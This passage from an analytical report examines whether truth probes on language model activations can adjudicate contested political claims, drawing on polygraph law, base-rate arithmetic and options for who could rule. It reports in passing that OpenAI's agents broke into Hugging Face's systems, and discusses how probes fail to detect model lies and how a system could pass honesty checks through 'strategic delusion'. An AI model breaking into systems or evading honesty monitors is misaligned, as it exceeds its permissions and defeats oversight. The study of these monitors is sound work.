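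A language model learns partly from what experts write, so a probe reading may also reflect their views. Suppose a probe gives high readings to 90 percent of the expert-backed claims that are true and 60 percent of those that are false. A high reading then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5, which would raise someone's confidence in the experts' view from 90 percent to about 93 percent. If the probe gave high readings to 90 percent of both groups, that person should stay at 90 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for contested claims.

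Probes have no credentials, but unlike a paid witness, they have no incentive to please a funder. In a study that Goldman cites, 38 percent of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A probe's builder may have such an incentive, so the citizen still needs to know who paid for the probe and who chose its labels.

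Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can sometimes check them. Only someone with astronomical training could work out in advance whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to check by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such answers right must know something laypeople do not, even if they cannot follow the method.

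Truth probes have a good record on claims about film genres and Spanish vocabulary, but people already knew the answers when the builders tested the probes. No truth probe has a record on claims that were still in dispute when it scored them.

### Judging the auditor

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic about what citizens can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that someone with a high school education and web access can judge scientific testimony by asking whether the person giving it has the right expertise, is honest, and is accountable to other researchers.

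She ranks witnesses by expertise, from laypeople up to the leaders of a field. Scientists from unrelated fields rank low, however distinguished they are in their own. An auditor with a doctorate in machine learning could therefore rank high as a witness on a model's activations but low on the origin of a virus. A headline that presents the probe's reading as a finding about the virus treats the auditor as a witness on the virus rather than on the activations.

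Anderson's signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and cherry-picked data. Her signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data or methods, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. For example, a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the critic repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic has not answered the palaeontologist.

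A probe cannot reply to criticism. An auditor could add new evidence to the prompt to see whether the reading changes, but Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text sometimes changed readings about as much as relevant evidence did. The citizen therefore has to apply Anderson's tests to the auditor, who can publish the label set, report the unflattering readings and answer the minister's objections.

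Anderson also advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts once there is one, and to suspend judgement until then. On climate change, she cites a 2004 survey in which 75 percent of scientific papers accepted human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. Her advice on the origin of COVID-19 would be to suspend judgement, and a probe reading of 0.15 is no reason to stop doing so.

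She acknowledges that many Americans could use these tests but don't. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with people's values. A probe reading that embarrassed one party would probably meet the same distrust.

### A lie detector in court

For more than a century, courts have dealt with machines that supposedly detect lies. In 1921 James Frye confessed to murdering a Washington doctor, then withdrew the confession and claimed he had made it for a share of the reward money. His lawyers turned to William Marston, a psychologist who believed that lying raises systolic blood pressure. Marston tested Frye in jail and concluded that Frye was innocent, according to *Frye's Backstory* (2014). The trial judge would not let Marston testify or repeat the test in front of the jury, which convicted Frye of second-degree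 murder.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the judge's decision to exclude the blood pressure test. The court required that a scientific method have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and found that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted the test.

The test may have influenced the jurors even though the court excluded it. They heard Frye's lawyers offer the results, and Marston later insisted that this had saved Frye from execution, though he had an obvious interest in believing so. A published probe reading could similarly affect public opinion even if the adjudicator refused to consider it.

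In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with a broader one. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some states still use the *Frye* test.

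Five years later, the Supreme Court considered the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as blood pressure, breathing and sweating. Edward Scheffer, an airman working undercover on drug investigations, had passed a polygraph test while denying drug use, but his urine contained methamphetamine. He wanted to cite the polygraph result at his court-martial, but military rules banned such evidence. The Court upheld the ban by 8 to 1, as CBS News reported in *Justices Uphold Lie-Detector Ban*. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Justice Thomas (1998) wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". Published estimates of its accuracy ranged from about 87 percent to little better than chance.

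Thomas also worried that jurors would defer to the polygraph's "aura of infallibility", and that trials would be sidetracked by arguments about the test questions and the examiner's skill. Only three other justices joined those passages, so they are not the ruling of the Court. But probe readings are likely to cause the same two problems. A decimal beside a politician's statement looks authoritative, and a hearing about a chatbot could easily be sidetracked by arguments about the probe's label sets.

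Scheffer argued that the government must consider polygraphs reliable because it used them so widely on its own staff. Thomas replied that screening employees is different from giving evidence at a trial, and has less severe consequences. By the same reasoning, Google's use of probes to detect cyberattack requests does not show that probes can settle political disputes.

The ruling let the military exclude polygraph evidence but did not require other courts to do so. *Frye's Backstory* counts 29 states that exclude it completely and 15 that admit it if both sides agreed before the test. Only New Mexico admits it routinely. Courts have also excluded lie detection by brain scan, which is probably the closest human equivalent to reading a model's activations.

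### Screening for rare spies

The best scientific review of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. In those studies, polygraphs detected lies at rates well above chance but far from perfect. The committee declined to extend this result to the screening of government employees, where the questions are vaguer and nobody knows whether there is any lie to find.

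It then showed why screening would be difficult even with a better test. The example has 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and an accuracy index of 0.90. That means a randomly chosen liar has a 90 percent chance of scoring as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person, which is more than the committee expected from real polygraphs. The final column follows from the committee's figures:

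| How the agency sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| To limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the second threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly. But an agency that simply cleared everyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test for something rare.

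The same test can be useful in one group and nearly worthless in another. The National Research Council considered a less accurate polygraph, set to catch half of all liars. It calculated that if half of the people tested were liars, 81 percent of those who failed would be lying. If only one in 1,000 were a liar, 0.4 percent of those who failed would be lying.

The committee advised agencies that screen employees to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It accepted that polygraphs might deter spies or prompt confessions, but these benefits depend on people believing in the test, and the same belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions. A developer might likewise steer its chatbot less if it feared a probe audit, even an inaccurate one, but the belief that made the audit a deterrent would also lead the public to trust the readings too much.

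### How truth probes would do under Daubert

The *Daubert* factors are a sensible checklist for any adjudicator, even though no known ruling applies them to a truth probe and many of the proposed uses would never reach a court.

Truth probes are easy to test when somebody knows the right answers, because anyone with the model and the probe can run new statements and count the errors. This test doesn't work on unsettled claims, because there are no known answers to compare the probe's results with.

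*Daubert* also requires evidence to fit the question. The Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help show how dark a night was, but not normally whether someone behaved irrationally that night. A probe reading might fit the question of whether a department's instructions changed what its chatbot represents as true, but it does not fit the question of how the pandemic began.

The peer-review record for truth probes is respectable but gives only limited support for deferring to them. Kozlowski and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark's work as a research conference paper and Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism as a philosophy journal article. The reviewed literature therefore includes strong arguments against treating probes as lie detectors. Kozlowski and colleagues' study, the most direct evidence on politics, dates from November 2026, so other teams have had little time to check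 it.

Standards are the weakest point, because no agreed rule specifies which layer, label set, baseline prompt or threshold to use in a political audit. The problem extends beyond probes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that AI auditing in general lacks clear standards for what makes an audit effective.

General acceptance depends on whose opinion counts. Polygraph examiners accept the polygraph, but the court in *Frye* looked for acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. For truth probes, the obvious group is researchers who study models' internals. Many of them accept that probes can separate true from false statements about simple facts. They have not accepted probes as a way to judge contested claims, and the UK researchers concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims even about what a model believes.

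### When dishonest answers are rare

The remaining factor, the error rate, is the easiest to misread. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 20 are dishonest, meaning that they contradict what the model otherwise represents as true. The probe catches 95 percent of the dishonest answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

dishonest answers flagged = 0.95 × 20 = 19

honest answers flagged = 0.05 × 980 = 49

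share of flags that are right = 19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%.

A newspaper could truthfully report that a 95 percent accurate probe had flagged 68 answers. Many readers would conclude that about 65 of those answers were dishonest, when only 19 were.

If 200 of the 1,000 answers were dishonest, the same probe would flag 190 correctly and 40 wrongly, so about 83 percent of its flags would be right. With only 20 dishonest answers, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2 percent for nine in ten flags to be right. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how common dishonest answers are before interpreting a flag, and nobody has a good estimate for chatbots on political subjects.

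A second test could help if it made its mistakes independently of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 correct flags and only two or three of the 49 wrong ones, so about 88 percent of the confirmed flags would be right. Another probe that misclassified the same sentences would confirm most of the wrong flags too.

The National Research Council made a similar point about medicine, where doctors can often follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test. Polygraph examiners have no such test. An auditor looking for steering can check better evidence than a second probe, such as the system prompt, the training records, or the chatbot's answers without the department's instructions. A flag can be a good reason to check that evidence, even if only 28 percent of flags are right.

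### Why error rates on simple facts do not carry over

The example assumed a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A real auditor would usually measure the rate on uncontroversial facts, because people agree on their labels. Kozlowski and colleagues set aside 1,840 statements from 230 Wikipedia articles for such a test. If a probe classifies 97 percent of them correctly, the usual formula for a random sample gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. That margin accounts only for the chance of having picked these statements instead of others of the same kind, so it does not apply to sentences about election fraud, which were not in the sample.

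The study's controversial statements have no true-or-false labels, so the probe's error rate on them is unknown. Anyone who quotes the probe's accuracy in a political dispute is using a figure measured on simple facts, which are a different kind of statement.

An accuracy figure measured on one kind of material can be badly wrong for another. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies that four open-weight models told under instructions to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something after a user revealed a harmful purpose. With the most training data and full access to the model's layers, the average score fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probes for a Llama model scored 0.49 on one of the new kinds. Training on more examples of the original lies often made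 results on the new ones slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original set. These probes were lie detectors, but truth probes also depend on new material resembling the material they were trained on.

On censored political subjects, the false-alarm rate for the larger Qwen model was 43 percent. At that rate, the auditor with 980 honest answers would get about 421 false flags alongside the 19 correct ones, so about 4 percent of the flags would be right.

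### The case for deferring to a probe

Opponents can test a truth probe themselves in ways they cannot test a human expert's judgement. If an auditor publishes all 4,097 parameters of a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the label set and the prompts, anyone who has the model can reproduce the reading almost exactly. They can also run the probe on 10,000 questions, change one word in each and run it again, which they could not do with a virologist the auditor had consulted.

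Most experts do less than this to meet Anderson's demand that researchers share their data and methods. Marston, by contrast, declined a legal scholar's suggestion to amplify the blood pressure readings so that jurors could watch them change, because he thought only trained psychologists should interpret the record.

Publication would also let laypeople see something like the track record that Goldman wanted. The minister could choose 500 settled claims about past disease outbreaks and run the auditor's probe on them. If it misclassified 150, she would have an objection any citizen could understand. If it misclassified five, her complaint about film genres would be much weaker, although those claims are settled and the ones about COVID-19 are not.

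A test can be consistent and still wrong. The National Research Council distinguishes reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring the right thing). A probe that responds to how often people assert a claim will give the same misleading number every time. But a probe's openness to testing also makes such faults easier to find. Researchers discovered how negation, personas and irrelevant text affect probes by running them under conditions they were poorly suited to, and a committee of experts is much harder to test this way.

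The argument therefore supports deferring to a probe only after hostile testers have tried and failed to break it on the kind of claim in dispute. No truth probe has met that condition for contested political claims. The case for deference is stronger on the narrow question of whether a department's instructions changed a chatbot's activations. If both sides can rerun the test and get the same result, a citizen has more reason to accept that result than either side's assurances.

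All of this depends on access to the model. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes had at most about 30,000 adjustable numbers. In most of the models, nearly all the benefit of seeing inside came from the single layer closest to the output, so an outside tester might need much less than the full model. But companies may allow very little. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. If a probe audit had similar limits, the public would have to take the reading on trust, as it does an expert's opinion.

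## Who could decide, and with what authority?

Even if the public trusted a truth probe, someone would still have to decide what to do with its readings, and being right does not by itself give anyone the authority to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American political philosopher David Estlund asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may correctly advise a patient to stop smoking and still have no right to confiscate the cigarettes. Likewise, an auditor whose probe correctly indicated the origin of COVID-19 would not gain the right to rewrite the health department's chatbot.

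### Reasons that opponents could accept

Estlund thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This is a version of public reason, the idea that people who use state power over one another must justify it with reasons their reasonable opponents could accept. A government that funds churches on the authority of scripture fails this test, even if the scripture is right. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with the idea, let officials rely on the methods and conclusions of science, but only "when these are not controversial" (*Political Liberalism*, 1993).

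Rawls would have officials rely on scientific conclusions only when these are not controversial. A probe reading on a contested claim would fail that condition today, because researchers dispute what probes measure. But the condition is hard to apply to the claim itself. If people could make a finding controversial just by rejecting it, those who deny the 2020 election result could stop officials from relying on the audits. Rawls and Estlund avoid this by counting only the objections of reasonable or qualified people, so someone must decide who those people are. One fair sign that a person qualifies is a willingness to name in advance the evidence that would change their mind.

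The usual reply to demands for consent is that policy cannot proceed until some facts are settled. In late 2020, state officials had to certify a winner whether or not the losing side agreed. Estlund himself allows for authority without consent in an emergency. He argues that after a plane crash, a passenger has a duty to follow a flight attendant's instructions for helping the injured, even if the passenger refuses.

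This reply justifies less than it seems to. Certifying an election decides who takes office without requiring anyone to believe the count was right. Many policy decisions can also be made without settling the disputed fact. Suppose a laboratory safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses if a laboratory caused the pandemic, and none otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of a laboratory origin is above 10 percent, so two officials who put that chance at 20 and 80 percent should both vote for it.

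### A standard of negligence

In *Truthful AI*, the most developed proposal for judging AI statements, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish a truthful system, which asserts only what is true, from an honest one, which asserts only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because evaluators can check a statement against the world without working out what it means for an AI to believe something. They also worry that honesty checks would encourage "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for asserting a falsehood, the system may come to believe it and then pass the check. A truth probe that compares a chatbot's answers with its activations is an honesty check, so a chatbot that had come to believe a falsehood could pass it too.

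Since no system can be perfectly truthful, Evans and colleagues would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as systems improve. Certification bodies would assess whether systems were reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would evaluate challenged statements, so evaluation would happen both before and after a system's release. Companies could set up these bodies, or a law could require them.

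Suppose an adjudicator decides that nobody should flatly assert a claim with more than a 20 percent chance of being false. If good current systems estimate a 50 percent chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, it is negligent for the health department's chatbot to state flatly that it did, or for a rival chatbot to state flatly that the virus came from an animal. The adjudicator can rule against both without deciding where the virus came from.

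The benchmark is weak because AI systems learn from much the same text. In February 2021 they might have put the chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory at 5 percent, which would have made the laboratory answer negligent and the animal answer acceptable. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that any mechanism will make mistakes, and they warn about political capture. They want adjudicators to target only egregious untruths, let systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid relying heavily on precedent.

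### Seven candidates

Evans and colleagues do not specify who would staff such bodies. There are at least seven options for who could adjudicate the health department's case, including no one. None of these candidates is known to have ruled on a probe reading, so the precedents below come from other kinds of dispute.

The table rates each candidate on that complaint. Competence means being able to get the answer right, independence means having no stake in it, and consent means the losing side could reasonably accept the decision. The ratings are judgements, explained below.

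| Adjudicator | Competence | Independence | Consent | Speed | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High on the model, low on the virus | Low | Low | Hours or days | Easy, if the developer wants to |
| Regulator | Moderate | Low when the government is a party | Low to moderate | Days to months | Changes with the government |
| Court | High on documents, low on open science | High | Moderate to high | Years | Slow but orderly |
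| Expert panel | High | Depends on who appoints it | Moderate | Months | Moderate |
| Citizen panel | Moderate, with good briefing | High | High | Weeks | Needs a new panel |
| Competing auditors | High on the model | Depends on who pays | Moderate | Days or weeks | Easy |
| No one | No ruling to get right | High | High | Immediate | No ruling to correct |

### The developer and its own tests

The developer could investigate the complaint fastest. It has the weights and the training records, it can run the chatbot with and without the department's instructions, and it can change the model the same week. But it also sells the product under investigation, and in this case the buyer is the minister who objects to the reading.

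The closest precedents are the tests developers run for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposing political positions, such as asking for an argument for Democratic healthcare policies and then for Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

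Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against others. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The graders disagreed most over Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

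Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 percent to 2.1 percent. A Claude model again did the grading.

OpenAI describes a different test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to grade the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

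OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, where liberal questions had the larger effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than the company's earlier models. OpenAI estimated from a sample of real use that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, up to 2 percent of the political answers could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01 percent.

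The *Washington Post* got a much less flattering result in June 2026. It put political questions written by researchers to several models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table combines the *Post*'s results, as given in Schorr's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (2026), with Anthropic's 2025 scores:

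| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Left only, *Post* | Right only, *Post* | Both, *Post* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| Meta | 66% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | – | 50% | 3% | 47% |

The *Post* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder. The four companies in both tests nevertheless rank in the same order, from Google to OpenAI. The top scores in Anthropic's test are too close for this to be strong evidence, but the tests may be detecting some of the same differences. The scores themselves differ greatly between the two tests, partly because 30 words leave little room for a second side.

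The *Post*'s results also depend on what "balanced" means. Grok and Gemini each gave left-only answers 7 percentage points more often than right-only ones, so they have the same net lean. But Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Grok in only 27 percent. A model that mentioned both sides every time but always recommended the left-wing policy would also look perfectly balanced by the *Post*'s method.

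Critics on the right don't accept OpenAI's definition of bias. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, objected to the company's emphasis on emotionally charged prompts because its own researchers had elicited what they considered bias with neutral ones. In one prompt, they asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown and requested a one-word answer followed by an explanation. The companies that define bias also face political pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

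Outside testers can get misleading results too. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that standard questionnaires partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person they infer is asking. A model may therefore give more left-leaning answers to someone it presumes is an academic than to an ordinary conservative user. An adjudicator should vary the apparent identity of the questioner.

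None of these tests would resolve the health department's complaint, because they measure balance, not accuracy. A chatbot could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally good essays arguing that there was and was not massive fraud in the 2020 election. The developer's tests are useful evidence for someone else to examine, but the developer should not have the final say on a complaint about its own product.

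### Separating a lean from bad reasoning

David Rozado, a computational social scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, have proposed measuring a model's political lean separately from how well it handles evidence. Their plan appears on a research-funding site as Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. Viewpoint preference (VP) measures whether a model describes one side's people and ideas more favourably. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers accurate recall, fair testing of hypotheses, calibrated forecasts and the ability to represent other perspectives. They define ideological bias as

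IB = VP × (1 − EI).

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 gets a bias score of 0.06 if its epistemic integrity is 0.9, and 0.36 if its integrity is 0.4. The reasoning is that a lean matters less when a model reached it by following the evidence. But a centrist model with a viewpoint preference of zero gets a bias score of zero even if its integrity is only 0.2. An agency that looked only at the bias score could therefore buy a chatbot that is equally unreliable across political viewpoints, so it would also have to set a minimum for integrity.

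The formula only moves the political argument to the integrity score, because somebody has to decide which facts a model should recall. Rozado and Tetlock's better idea is the turnabout test, which keeps the evidence the same and changes only the political cue. An evaluator can then detect a double standard without knowing the right answer.

In 2026, Rozado reported on Manifund that the pair had run such tests on 30 language models. When they changed only the politics of the person behind a mathematical proof, a CV or a piece of code, the models leaned modestly to the left, and more capable models leaned less. When the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked, the lean was larger and was no smaller in more capable models. Telling the models to be rigorous or to ignore political cues helped only partly.

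In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) found signs of a related fault in an exploratory audit of two chat models. The models' expectations about a source's position seemed to affect how they assessed its argument. He proposes an "epistemic constitution" for AI, a set of explicit rules for assigning credibility and expressing confidence that people could read and contest. With such rules, the losing side could at least dispute the basis for a judgment, which a probe reading alone does not provide.

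An auditor could run a turnabout test on the health department's chatbot. The auditor would invent an outbreak, give the chatbot the same evidence twice, and change only whether the government favours a laboratory or an animal as the source. If the chatbot's conclusion changes to match the government's, it is deferring to authority. The auditor could run the same test on the probe. But a model can apply a bad standard consistently, so passing would not show that the model's answer about COVID-19 was right.

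### A regulator or a court

A regulator can demand records from a company and order it to change its product, and in a democracy voters can remove the government that oversees the regulator. The Federal Trade Commission's draft policy would give one agency part of this role. Relying on a regulator is a problem in the hypothetical complaint because the department and the regulator may answer to the same president or cabinet.

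A 2019 Singapore law against online falsehoods lets any minister order a person or platform to publish a correction to a statement if the minister considers the statement false and the correction in the public interest. In January 2020, a Malaysian rights group alleged that Singapore's prison officers used brutal methods in executions. Within a week, the home affairs minister ordered corrections. The allegation may well have been false, but the first official to rule on it was the one whose ministry runs the prisons. A health minister with that power could order an auditor to post a notice calling a probe reading false.

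Courts are more independent, and they have already ruled on facts about the 2020 election. Dominion, a voting machine company, sued Fox News for broadcasting claims that its machines had rigged the vote. In March 2023, a Delaware judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false, leaving other issues for a jury. Fox settled the next month for $787.5 million. Fox also had to hand over internal messages in the lawsuit, which showed that prominent hosts and executives had privately doubted the claims. Those messages were far better evidence that Fox broadcast claims its own people doubted than a probe reading is that a chatbot's answers conflict with its activations.

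The ruling on falsity took two years. Courts also need a dispute between parties with something at stake. A vendor that had lost its contract over the chatbot could probably sue the department, but a citizen who had only read a misleading answer might not be able to.

A court can decide a case without settling the underlying fact, because a party that has to prove a claim loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the department had to prove a laboratory origin, it would lose on today's public evidence. The judge would have found only that the claim was unproven, but journalists might well report that the court had ruled out a laboratory leak. A court is therefore a poor place to determine the virus's origin, though it is a good place to find out who instructed the chatbot to say what.

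### The science court that never sat

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, thought ordinary courts and committees were bad at technical questions. In 1967 he proposed a new institution for scientific judgement, which became known as the science court. A presidential advisory task force he led published a detailed version in 1976. Advocates for each side would list the factual claims they would defend. The other side would accept or challenge each claim, and the advocates would cross-examine one another on the challenged ones. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result. They would publish their findings and the gaps in the evidence but make no policy recommendations.

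No government ever established a science court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values cleanly, since choosing which facts to try is already a political decision. Others feared that an official verdict would carry too much weight and outlast the evidence for it. The parties also had to agree to take part. In the 1970s, Minnesota's governor proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the line's opponents and the power companies could not agree on the terms.

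*Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark that tests how language models convey the positions of political parties, divides the work in a similar way. Judges answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response adds charged language or presents a party's view as fact. A separate scoring rule turns the answers into marks, penalising false certainty when evidence is missing and false uncertainty when evidence is clear. A panel could likewise find that the health department's chatbot expressed certainty and that the public evidence is incomplete, and leave the penalty to someone else, though whoever wrote the scoring rule would still have a good deal of power.

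In 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration tried something close to a science court when it asked a board of three outside scientists whether the sweetener aspartame was safe. The board advised against approval until there was more research on brain tumours in animals. A new commissioner overruled it the following year and approved aspartame. The arrangement was consistent with Estlund's point, because the experts advised and a public official decided, but it also shows how easily an official can set aside a panel's findings.

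For the health department's complaint, an expert panel would need specialists in both model activations and viruses, since few people understand both. Finding independent members would be harder, because the people who know most about a narrow subject often have money or reputations at stake in it. Peter Daszak, who organised the February 2020 *Lancet* statement against laboratory theories, led a non-profit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and he also served on the WHO-convened team. Kantrowitz's judges from neighbouring fields are probably the best compromise.

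### A politically balanced panel of citizens

A panel of ordinary citizens would have fewer such conflicts. Unlike participants in the bridging system on X, its members would hear the same evidence, question witnesses and have to produce a statement. Oregon has used panels like this for ballot measures since 2010. On each panel, about two dozen voters, chosen to reflect the state's population and party balance, spent several days hearing advocates and experts, then wrote a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' pamphlet.

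The losing side could accept a citizens' panel more readily than one of scientists or officials, because the members would include people like its own supporters. It is less certain that the panel could understand a dispute about label sets and baseline prompts. The organisers would also choose the witnesses and write the briefing, so a skilful organiser could steer the result without appointing the members.

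The panel's voting rule also matters. Suppose a panel of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans needs a three-quarters majority to issue a finding. Seven members could then block a statement that no massive fraud occurred in the 2020 election, even if all the others accepted the audits. A simple majority would remove that veto but would let either party pass a finding with one vote from the other.

Citizens could instead judge whether an answer is fair. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes surveying people on each side and choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it least. If 85 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives approve of one answer, and 60 percent of each approve of another, the second wins. *AI's Political Architecture* describes research on how Americans perceive slant in AI answers,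 so such surveys are practical.

This would suit the question of COVID-19's origin, where a good answer describes both accounts. It would work badly on the claim that fraud decided the election, because people who believe it might approve only of an answer that treats the matter as open. Fairness to opponents is a reasonable standard for presenting values and unsettled questions, but it should not determine how a chatbot reports a vote count.

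### Auditors who compete

Several organisations could examine the health department's chatbot separately and publish their methods, so that readers could compare the results. If one auditor used a badly chosen label set, a rival would have a reason to expose it. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government. The argument is sound, although Forum AI has an interest in it because it sells evaluation.

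Forum AI assembled a bipartisan group of experts and trained AI judges on their evaluations. In May 2026 it reported on more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. About 54 percent therefore failed without a factual error, so most failures depended on judgements about bias or sources.

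That 90 percent and OpenAI's estimate of under 0.01 percent measure different things on different questions, but someone comparing them could conclude that one of the organisations was dishonest. Competition between auditors produces this kind of confusion unless they share at least some test questions and publish the separate parts of their scores.

The other problem is how auditors are paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid competing agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. Developers who chose their own probe auditors could likewise switch to more lenient ones. A public fund that assigned auditors at random would remove much of the auditors' incentive to be lenient, but someone would have to run the fund.

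Access also limits what auditors can compare. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* tested ten models and found more political bias overall in the open-source ones. Outsiders can probe open models without permission, so a market of independent probe auditors would know the more biased open models better than the closed models that more people use.

Of the seven, competing auditors with proper access are the best choice for the narrow question of whether the department's instructions changed the chatbot's answer. They can rerun each other's tests within days, and neither the minister nor the developer has to trust any one of them. If they disagree, or if the department refuses to hand over the instructions, a court can compel the evidence.

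### Publishing without a ruling

The chatbot can give an acceptable answer about where COVID-19 came from without anyone ruling on the question. A public register could list the chatbot's answer, the probe readings, the department's position and the objections to each, without giving a verdict. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophical paper on how information reaches the public, supports this approach. It warns that treating AI as a superior, central intermediary could harm the human intermediaries citizens rely on, and favours a decentralised system in which those intermediaries challenge one another's claims.

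Intelligence agencies have long recorded disagreements this way. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same document because it did not find the evidence compelling, and the bureau turned out to be right. A public version released that month omitted the dissent. Publishing a disagreement protects the public only if the minority's reasons are included and attributed.

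The same neutrality would mislead people about the 2020 election. A register that listed only an official's claim of massive fraud and a probe reading of 0.08 would make a settled question look like a dispute between an official and a machine. The register should list the audits and court rulings first.

The chatbot also has to answer questions before any panel has met. It could report that the department believes the virus came from a laboratory, that US intelligence agencies have disagreed, and that no public evidence has settled the question. That answer is true whichever account is right, and it still tells the public the minister's position. Attribution alone would not be enough for the election office. "This office believes that massive fraud occurred" may accurately report the official position, but the answer is misleading unless it adds that the audits found none.

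## How would an appeal against a probe reading work?

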